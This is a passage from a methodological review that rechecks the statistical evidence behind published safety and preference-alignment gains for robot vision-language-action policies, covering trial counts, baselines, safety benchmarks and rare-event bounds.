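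The robot searches homes for objects and picks them up. The scenes include tight corners, obstacles the robot has seen but can no longer see, fragile items crowded together, objects close to falling, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. For rules about a single moment, the cost is 1 for every time step in violation. For rules about a sequence of events, such as making a knife fall off a table, the cost is 1 in total. A robot that scrapes along a wall for 50 steps can therefore incur 50 times the cost of one that knocks a knife off a table.

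The next table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, a reinforcement-learning method without safety constraints, and SPOC-DINOv2, an imitation policy. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cumulative cost per trial.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | SPOC-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 43.0%, cost 13.5 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 |
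| Find and pick up | 63.7%, cost 8.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |

SafeVLA's headline result is a cumulative cost 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. This figure compares the sums of the three costs, which are 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA. Averaging the three relative reductions, as GRAPE does for its headline figure, would have given 87.0%. SafeVLA didn't lower its cost by doing less, since success rose by about 3 points on average and didn't fall on any task.

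The last row shows that cost can be misleading by itself. On the combined task, SPOC-DINOv2 completed only 14% of its trials, but its cost was less than a third of FLaRe's, which would make it look much safer.

SafeVLA's remaining cost on that task averages about eight violating steps per trial. Every trial might include eight such steps, or one trial in ten might include 81 and the rest none. The budget applies to the average, so training treats these two cases as equally good, although the second could damage the furniture much more. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this kind of soft penalty leaves some violations in place or makes policies too cautious. Its method estimates which situations the robot can still get out of safely, and trains the policy for reward inside that region and for recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports a cumulative cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's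 and a success rate 0.13 higher.

### Safety benchmarks for VLA models

Ordinary LIBERO scenes contain few hazards, so *VLSA* (2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks either close to the target object or in the arm's path. It reports the collision avoidance rate, which is the share of trials with no collision, alongside the success rate. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the same benchmark with 50 trials per task, adds obstacles that move during the trial, and also reports the share of trials that succeed without a collision. It counts contact with any obstacle other than the target as a collision, while GRAPE does not define what counts as one.

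A good score on such a benchmark can depend on information that a real robot wouldn't have. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) steers a policy around SafeLIBERO's obstacles using their exact positions from the simulator. According to the paper, this isolates control from perception. The experiment is reasonable, but a robot in a home has to handle both.

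Benchmarks also differ in how they combine success and safety. Fan and colleagues report that VLA-Arena has 170 tasks, including five safety suites, and adds up a cost over the whole trial. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) makes safety a condition for success, so a robot that delivers the object after a violation fails the trial. Success rates on LIBERO-Safety and LIBERO are therefore not comparable.

Fan and colleagues analyse recorded trials without changing the tasks. They count a trial as unsafe if it exceeds any limit that applies to the task. The limits include a contact force of 200 N, 5 mm of movement by an object the robot should have left alone, and a 15-degree tilt of a held object. Tilting doesn't count when the task requires it, as in putting a bottle into a wine rack.

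A yes-or-no limit treats 201 N and 500 N alike, so the benchmark also scores severity. For a signal with largest value *x*, limit $\tau$ and a second value *s* that marks a severe violation, the score is

$$d=\min\left(1,\frac{\max(0,\,x-\tau)}{s-\tau}\right)$$

For contact force, $\tau$ is 200 N and *s* is 400 N. A peak of 201 N therefore scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5 and 500 N scores 1. Each trial gets the score of its worst violation.

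Fan and colleagues ran 200 trials per policy on each of LIBERO's four suites and 50 on each of 18 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa-365, another simulated benchmark. The last column of the table is the success rate minus the published rate of unsafe successes.

| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Trials without a violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 58.6% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 70.2% |
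| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 23.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 44.2% |

Each of the 15 policies that succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO trials broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its trials. A high success rate on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence of safe movement. A low violation rate can also be misleading. OpenVLA had fewer unsafe trials than GR00T-N1.7, but it completed the task safely less often. In the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had almost the same violation rate as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but nearly twice as many safe successes.

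The absolute rates depend on the chosen limits. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful trial by every policy broke a limit. Either the task requires some contact or none of the nine policies has learned to avoid it. Moderate changes to the limits left the policies' ranking mostly unchanged, so the benchmark is better for comparing policies than for estimating how dangerous any one policy is.

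### Preferences between two successes

Fan and colleagues also tested whether preference alignment can use these safety labels. They ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements in LIBERO's Spatial suite. Nearly all attempts succeeded, but about one in eight successes broke a limit, almost always by nudging a neighbouring object more than 5 mm. They formed 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same arrangement, then trained the policy on these pairs with a version of DPO that also teaches it to imitate the safe attempt.

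Both attempts in each pair complete the task, so success can't outweigh safety as it does with GRAPE's stated weights. The experiment also includes filtered imitation, the baseline that GRAPE lacks. The table gives results from 200 trials with new starting arrangements.

| Training | Success | Trials without a violation | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
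| Imitation of random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Imitation, focused on the two least safe tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| DPO, first run | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| DPO, second run | 97.0% | 89.5% | 8.0% |
| DPO, third run | 99.0% | 88.5% | 11.0% |

All three DPO runs produced fewer violations than the base policy, while success changed little. If the trials are independent, only the first run's reduction is significant on its own (z-test, p = 0.002, compared with 0.18 and 0.30 for the other two). Every policy started from the same 200 arrangements, so a matched test might be more sensitive.

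The evidence for preference training over imitation is weaker. DPO averaged 90.8% violation-free trials, 2.8 points more than the best imitation policy, but its runs differed by 6 points, and each imitation method had only one run. If Fan and colleagues had done only the third DPO run, DPO and the best imitation policy would have looked equally good.

The gain is also narrow. Two of the ten tasks produced 24 of the base policy's 29 unsafe successes, and the same program labelled the training pairs and scored the test. Within those limits, the paper gives better evidence than GRAPE that preference training can make a policy safer, because it defines what counts as a violation and reports the number of trials, the unsafe successes and results from repeated training runs.

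### Rare events

A nudged bowl is common enough to count in 200 trials. The accidents that matter most, such as injuring someone, should be far rarer, and a test may well include none. Suppose a harmful event has probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

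If a policy completes n trials without a harmful event, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate of such events is about 3/n. Thirty clean trials are therefore compatible with a harmful event in almost one trial in ten, and 300 with one in a hundred. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. A robot that does 100 jobs a day could still have a harmful event about every ten days at that rate.

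Fan and colleagues ran a small test on a low-cost robot arm. The robot tried ten times to put a package of strawberry jello in a box and never displaced another object. This is weak evidence of safety, because the exact upper bound on the displacement rate is still 26% (the approximation 3/*n* is too rough with so few trials). Over all four objects in the test, the robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials. In four of those successes, the package slipped or fell too early but still ended up in the box. The arm had no suitable force sensors, so the team had to leave out the limits on contact force and judge the rest from video.

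Comparing two policies on rare events is harder still. If alignment cut an accident rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 47,000 trials per policy, more than any laboratory will run on a robot.

A practical alternative is to stage the hazard in every trial, as SafeLIBERO does with its obstacles. If the base policy hits a staged obstacle in 40% of trials and the aligned policy in 20%, 82 trials per policy are enough to detect the difference. Converting the result into accidents per day requires estimating how often such obstacles occur in real homes. Researchers can also track near misses with measures such as the smallest clearance or the peak force in each trial, which vary even when nothing goes wrong. But small clearances predict accidents only if both come from the same kind of movement, which may not be true of a dropped knife.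 Simulators can supply large numbers of trials, although *LIBERO-Safety* acknowledges that they can't fully reproduce real contact forces, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

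## Rechecking the other published gains

The weaknesses in GRAPE's evidence come down to five questions, which apply equally well to other papers:

1. How many trials did the team run, over how many tasks and training runs?
2. Does the 95% interval for the difference between the policies exclude zero?
3. Is there a baseline that shares everything with the aligned policy except the preferences?
4. Did the team keep the test separate from the training data and from the choice of settings?
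5. Did the team measure safety directly or infer it from something else?

A missing answer isn't evidence against the method. For example, readers can't calculate an interval if a paper omits the number of trials, but the gain may still be real. The intervals below treat trials as independent, so most are probably too narrow.

### NORA-1.5 in simulation

To build preference pairs for NORA-1.5, Hung and colleagues sample several candidate actions from the policy in each recorded situation and score them without carrying them out. The combined score for a candidate *a* is

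$$R(a)=-\lVert J(o_g)-W(o_t,a)\rVert_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a^*-a\rVert_1$$

Here $J(o_g)$ is the compressed goal image, $W(o_t,a)$ is the world model's prediction, and $a^*$ is the demonstrated action. The goal image is either the last image in the demonstration (the end goal) or the one a few steps ahead (the subgoal). The team trained several aligned versions of NORA-1.5 using different parts of this score.

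| Ranking used for DPO | LIBERO | Simpler-Env, matched images | Simpler-Env, varied scenes | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 94.5% | 77.9% | 70.7% | 74 of 130 |
| Distance to demonstrated action | 94.9% | 81.2% | 72.5% | 75 of 130 |
| End goal | 95.0% | 76.4% | 72.5% | not reported |
| Subgoal | not reported | 78.7% | 72.2% | not reported |
| End goal and distance | 94.8% | 82.8% | 71.9% | 80 of 130 |
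| Subgoal and distance | not reported | 79.0% | 73.0% | 91 of 130 |

Hung and colleagues' main results use a different version of the ranking for each setting: end goal for LIBERO, end goal and distance for Simpler-Env, and subgoal and distance for the robot. Each version scored highest in its setting, except that the Simpler-Env version scored the lowest of the five in varied scenes. Choosing a version by its test score tends to overstate the gain, as with TGRPO's best-of-several scores. Averaged over all five rankings, DPO raised success in Simpler-Env by 1.7 points both with matched images and in varied scenes, compared with headline gains of 4.9 and 1.2 points respectively.

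On LIBERO, each policy ran 500 trials per suite across four suites, repeated with three seeds. If that means 6,000 trials per policy, the gain of 0.5 points has a confidence interval of −0.3 to 1.3 (p = 0.20). Detecting a true gain of this size with 80% power would take nearly 30,000 trials per policy.

For Simpler-Env, the paper reports more than 1,000 trials in total, averaged over two runs, but not the number in each column. The 4.9-point gain would be borderline significant with 500 trials per policy (p = 0.051) and clearly significant with 1,000 (p = 0.006). The 1.2-point gain would need about 11,000 trials per policy to reach significance. The repeated runs on both benchmarks appear to differ only in their evaluation seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

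DPO removed about 9% of the base policy's failures on LIBERO, 22% in Simpler-Env with matched images, and only 4% in varied scenes. Hung and colleagues attribute the small gain on LIBERO to the base policy's high score, which left little to improve. This explanation is incomplete because it can't account for the small gain in varied scenes, where the base policy failed in 29% of its trials.

### NORA-1.5 on the robot

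The real-robot tests used a Galaxea A1 arm, which was absent from the model's pretraining data. The team recorded 1,000 demonstrations on it and compared NORA-1.5 with other models on nine tasks, such as putting an orange on a plate with a banana nearby. To compare NORA-1.5 with and without DPO, the team added four harder tasks with more distracting objects, for a total of 13 tasks with ten trials each. The policy tested on the robot generates its actions as tokens, but the main simulated results come from the flow-matching version, so the robot tests don't show whether that version's gains carry over to real hardware.

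With the best ranking, successes rose from 74 to 91 of 130, a gain of 13 percentage points with an interval of 1 to 24 (Fisher's test, p = 0.04). The team tried three rankings on the robot, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.12. The results by task are more encouraging, with DPO doing better on eight tasks, equally well on five and worse on none (sign test, p = 0.008, or 0.02 after the same correction). Every policy started from the same ten positions in each task, but the published totals, like GRAPE's, aren't enough for a matched test.

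The result depends a good deal on the four extra tasks. On the original nine, successes rose from 64 to 72 of 90, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). On the four added tasks, they rose from 10 to 19 of 40 (p = 0.06). Adding harder tasks is sensible because they leave more room for improvement. But Hung and colleagues don't state whether they chose these tasks before seeing any results with DPO, and adding tasks until a gain appears would be p-hacking.

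The robot also grasped the right object more often, in 109 of 130 trials, up from 94 (p = 0.04). It grasped a distractor in 12 of 100 trials, down from 16, but that difference is well within sampling error (p = 0.54). On one task, putting a mango on a plate beside an apple, a grape and an orange, these mistakes rose from two to five in ten trials. The paper doesn't report collisions or contact forces, so its closest measure of safety is how often the robot picked up the wrong object.

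Hung and colleagues also report that the aligned policy needed 7.0 action chunks on average to grasp the target, down from 9.7. A chunk is a short sequence of actions that the policy plans at once, so using fewer chunks suggests that the arm reaches the object more directly. The paper doesn't report the spread or how many grasps were averaged, so the two averages alone can't show whether the 28% reduction is real. If they cover all 94 and 109 correct grasps, the difference is statistically significant as long as the standard deviation is below about 10 chunks. If they come from one trial per task, the standard deviation would have to be below about 3.

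### Ranking by distance to a demonstration

When the winner of a pair is the action closer to the demonstration, DPO teaches much the same thing as SFT. A simplified policy makes this easy to see. Suppose the policy chooses how far to move the arm sideways by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation *s*. SFT on the demonstrated movement $a^*$ pushes the mean in the direction

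$$\frac{a^*-\mu}{s^2}$$

while the first step of DPO on a winner $a^w$ and a loser $a^l$ pushes it in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{a^w-a^l}{s^2}$$

Suppose the policy moves 4 cm on average and the demonstrator moved 6 cm. If the policy proposes 5 cm and 3 cm, 5 cm wins because it is closer to 6 cm. The numerator in both formulas is then 2 cm, so both methods push the average movement up towards 6 cm. Some pairs, such as 6 cm and 9 cm, can push it the wrong way, but the average push over many pairs is towards the demonstration.

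An improvement from this kind of DPO could therefore come from further training on the original demonstrations. Continuing SFT on the same recordings for the same number of updates, and testing that policy too, would show whether it does. This baseline is also relevant to the world-model score, because the goal images come from the demonstrations. An action scores well on the subgoal when its predicted result looks like what the demonstrator's camera recorded a few steps later.

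The paper's result tables contain no such baseline and compare each aligned version only with the SFT policy it started from. This matters most in Simpler-Env, where ranking by distance alone accounts for 3.3 of the 4.9 points gained with matched images. On the robot, the same ranking produced 75 successes, compared with 74 for the base policy. Pulling the policy closer to the demonstrations evidently did little there, so continued SFT would probably not have matched the 91 successes of the best version. However, the difference between 91 and 75 is only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

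Hung and colleagues attribute the weak result on the robot to ranking by distance, which penalizes every movement except the one in the recording, even though several movements can complete the same task. If they are right, the world model helps by crediting the other successful movements, which SFT can't do. A continued-SFT baseline would test this explanation directly.

### When the goal is a preferred style

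Success rates are the wrong measure for some preference methods. In the tests of RAPL, the base policies could already pick up a cup, pick up a bag of chips and put a fork in a bowl. Tian and colleagues, who developed RAPL, wanted the robot to do these tasks the way a user would like, holding the cup and fork by their handles and the bag by its edge.

The paper tested each policy from 15 random arrangements per task, and the user graded each result as good or bad. It reports the share of good results rounded to one decimal place, so some of the counts could be off by one.

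| Training of the policy | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 of 45 |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 4–5 | 1–2 | 6 | 11–13 of 45 |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 10–11 | 6 | 6 | 22–23 of 45 |
| RAPL | 20 | 12 | 7–8 | 10–11 | 29–31 of 45 |
| Rankings made by hand | 100 | 10–11 | 10–11 | 9 | 29–31 of 45 |

RAPL's gain over the base policy is about 40 points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 56 (p < 0.001). Only the cup task shows a significant gain individually (p = 0.003). The ordinary reward model with 20 rankings is a well-matched baseline because it learned from the same human judgements, and it didn't improve on the base policy at all. This is good evidence that RAPL learns more from a small number of rankings than an ordinary reward model does.

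The headline claim that RAPL needs five times less human data is harder to confirm. It rests on RAPL doing as well with 20 rankings as the policy trained on 100. Their totals are about equal, but with 45 trials each, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 points in either direction. The two policies also had different amounts of training data, because RAPL used its 20 rankings to generate 200 artificial ones. RAPL's lead over the ordinary reward model with 60 rankings isn't significant whichever counts are right (p between 0.09 and 0.29).

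The way the robot chose its movements may also exaggerate how much the policy changed. In each trial it sampled 100 plans, sorted them into four groups and carried out the most likely one. Suppose the plans for some arrangement fall into only two groups, and the base policy grips the cup's handle in 45 of the 100. The robot would then always grip the cup elsewhere. If fine-tuning raised the number to 55, it would always grip the handle, and the score for that arrangement would rise from 0% to 100% after a shift of ten plans. This is a fair test of a robot that always acts on its most likely plan, but the improvement could be much smaller for one that draws a single plan at random, as diffusion policies usually do.

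The same end-user supplied the rankings and judged the results. This is reasonable when the goal is to please that user, but the paper doesn't state whether the user knew which policy was running. The comparison also omits filtered imitation, which here would mean SFT on only the attempts the user liked.

A preference can also work against the original task, as it does in one of three experiments by Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025). Their method, *FDPP*, fine-tunes diffusion policies in simulation. For each preference, a person compares 1,024 pairs of situations, the team trains a reward model on the answers, and PPO adjusts the policy to earn more of that reward. In the first experiment, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and has to stay out of a forbidden part of the table. In the other two, it stacks one cube on another, and the person prefers the cubes centred in one experiment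 and turned the same way in the other.

| Preference | What the preference concerns | Success | Average length of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the forbidden area | see below | 98% → 90% | 58 → 120 steps |
| Centre the cubes | Final offset: 3.9 → 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% | 122 → 131 steps |
| Align the cubes | Final angle: 33° → 21° | 88% → 96% | 122 → 118 steps |

The fine-tuned pushing policy took twice as long because it had to go round the forbidden area. A drop in success is a plausible result of that detour, and someone who cares about avoiding the area might gladly accept it. In cube stacking, a well-centred stack is also more stable, so following the preference also helps with the task.

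The paper doesn't state the number of test trials, but all the success rates are even percentages, which suggests there were 50. In that case, both the 8-point fall (p = 0.20) and the 8-point rise (p = 0.27) could be due to chance. With 100 trials, the fall would be statistically significant (p = 0.03). The results therefore don't show whether the method customizes behaviour "without compromising performance" in pushing, as the paper claims.

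Chen and colleagues appear to have mislabelled their measurement of the forbidden area. They describe the figures as the percentage of trials that entered the area, and report 0 for the original policy and 100 for the fine-tuned one, which would mean that fine-tuning made the robot enter the area every time. The pictures in the paper show the fine-tuned policy keeping to the other side, so the figures are probably the percentage of trials that avoided the area. If so, they directly measure compliance with a simple safety rule and show a very large effect, whatever the exact number of trials.

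The results also depend on a setting that limits how much alignment can change the policy. With a weak limit, the pushing policy followed the preference but became much worse at the task. Chen and colleagues don't report whether they chose the limit using trials separate from the final test.

### Freeform Preference Learning

Freeform Preference Learning claims the largest gain of the papers examined here, 38 points. Its abstract attributes this figure to four real and two simulated tasks, but it matches the average gain on the real-robot tasks alone (75%, compared with 37% for filtered imitation).

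Torne and colleagues compare their method with several baselines that are well suited to the third question. One is filtered imitation with the original demonstrations included. Another learns from a single "overall quality" judgement per pair of attempts, with extra pairs so that it receives about as many labels as the freeform method. For folding shorts, matching the number exactly would have cost too much. This second baseline uses the same network as the freeform method and the same way of turning rewards into a policy, so any remaining gap between them should come from judging the qualities separately.

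| Robot task | Filtered imitation | Single overall preference | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Fold shorts | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 6 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 17 of 21 |

The paper states that each method had 20 trials per task, but the cube-task percentages are consistent with 21 trials, or seven for each of three bowls. The table-setting scores vary too little from trial to trial to be pass-or-fail results, so they probably include partial credit.

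The interval for the 38-point gain is about 26 to 50 points. The gain over filtered imitation is significant for the toast (p = 0.03) and the cube (p = 0.002), but not for the shorts (p = 0.11). The cube task inflates the average somewhat. It tests whether a user can tell the finished policy which bowl to use, and the baselines have no good way to receive that request. They placed the cube almost at random, so they succeeded about one time in three. Without this task, the gain is still large at 33 points, with an interval of about 19 to 47.

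The robot and simulated results suggest different sources for the gain. On the robot, the single-preference baseline averaged 34%, no better than filtered imitation, so the benefit seems to depend on separate judgements. In a simulated task where the robot puts two objects into containers in the right order, filtered imitation succeeded in 9% of trials, a single preference in 79% and freeform preferences in 84%. Nearly all of the gain in that task came from using preferences at all. The last two figures have standard errors of 6 and 9 points over three training seeds, so the advantage of freeform preferences could be chance.

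A second simulated task gives clearer evidence for the separate judgements. The demonstrations showed the robot putting a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The freeform policy learned to use the right peg quickly, taking 253 steps on average, while the baselines took between 334 and 406. Learning a combination absent from the demonstrations is a more specific kind of generalization than success on a loosely defined set of unseen tasks.

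The robot results appear to come from one training run per method and task, so the variation between runs is unknown. Safety is also unmeasured. The annotators judged carefulness and damage to the surroundings. Torne and colleagues write that some baselines often dropped the plates, but they give no count of drops or damage for any policy.

### Repeated training on a real robot

Repeating the training takes much more work on a robot than in a simulator, because each new network needs its own set of physical trials. In the FlowPRO experiments, Wu and colleagues trained every method with three seeds on each of the four tasks and tested each resulting policy in 100 trials with randomized starting positions. That makes 1,200 robot trials per method, four times as many as GRAPE had.

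The choice of baselines is equally careful. All the methods started from the same SFT policy and used the same data collection procedure. One baseline uses GRAPE's loss. Another, DAgger-Buffered, imitates the same human corrections as FlowPRO and mixes old and new data in the same proportions, but has no preference term. If FlowPRO beats it, the likely reason is the robot's recorded mistakes and the loss that uses them.

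Three runs are few for measuring how much runs differ. For a policy that succeeds 93% of the time, scores over 100 trials vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, even if all the trained networks are equally good. With that much variation, a t-test that treats the three runs as the sample can confirm a lead of about 6 points. FlowPRO's success rates of 92% to 99% therefore support the claim that it beats any baseline that scored well below 90% on the same task. Confirming smaller leads would take more training runs. The tests of the individual parts of the loss are less thorough, covering only the cosmetics-packing task after one round of fine-tuning.

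The broader robot-learning system in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses FlowPRO's loss and its method of rewinding the robot to collect corrections. This suggests the procedure is practical, but confirming the gain would take another comparison with a baseline like DAgger-Buffered, preferably in a different laboratory.

Tests as large as FlowPRO's are still unusual. *OVOGO*, which improves a policy using estimated values instead of preferences, tests each method in 20 trials on a real arm with a five-fingered hand. If the baseline succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, a new method has to succeed in at least 17, a gain of 35 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant under Fisher's test.

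### The claims side by side

The table applies the five questions to each claim. It includes GRAPE, HAPO and the DPO experiment in SafeVLA-Bench, which earlier sections examined in detail. "Not given" means the paper omits the information, and it isn't evidence that the method had no effect.

| Method and test | Reported gain | Trials per policy | What survives | What would be needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
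| GRAPE | Success up 51.79% in-domain and 58.20% on unseen tasks; collision rate down 37.44% | 300 on the robot; probably 950 in Simpler-Env; not given for robot collisions | Higher success over all tasks together; fewer simulated collisions, by an undefined measure | Filtered imitation, repeated training, a list of practised tasks, a definition of collision |
| HAPO | Superior generalization and robustness; 7.5 points over the base policy in simulation | 200 or 600 in simulation; 80 on the main robot task | A lead over imitation of the same corrections on the robot | Repeated training; imitation with a penalty for drifting |
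| SafeVLA-Bench, DPO | Unsafe successes down from 14.5% to between 5.5% and 11% | 200 for each of three training runs | Fewer violations in every run; an advantage over imitation is uncertain | Repeated runs of the imitation baselines; more varied tasks |
| NORA-1.5, LIBERO | 0.5 points | Probably 6,000 | No established gain | Harder tasks, or nearly 30,000 trials |
| NORA-1.5, Simpler-Env | 4.9 points with matched images; 1.2 in varied scenes | Not given for each test | The first gain is plausible; the second is unresolved | Trial counts, continued SFT, a ranking chosen in advance |
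| NORA-1.5, robot success | 13 points | 130 | Moderate evidence of a gain, mostly on the harder tasks | Continued SFT, repeated training, new trials of the chosen version |
| NORA-1.5, speed of grasping | 7.0 action chunks instead of 9.7 | Not given | Can't be judged | The number of grasps and their spread |
| RAPL | Equal alignment with five times less human data | 45 | A large shift towards the user's preference; equality is open to within about 20 points | More trials, blind grading, filtered imitation |
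| FDPP | New preferences met without loss of performance | Not given; probably 50 | Closer match to the preferences; the effect on success is unresolved | Trial counts, repeated training, a test on a robot |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 38 points | About 80 on the robot | A large gain over filtered imitation, about 33 points without the steering task | Repeated training on the robot; counts of drops and damage |
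| FlowPRO | Highest success on all four tasks (92–99%) | 300 per task, over three training runs | Leads of more than about 6 points | Repetition in another laboratory; more runs for small leads |
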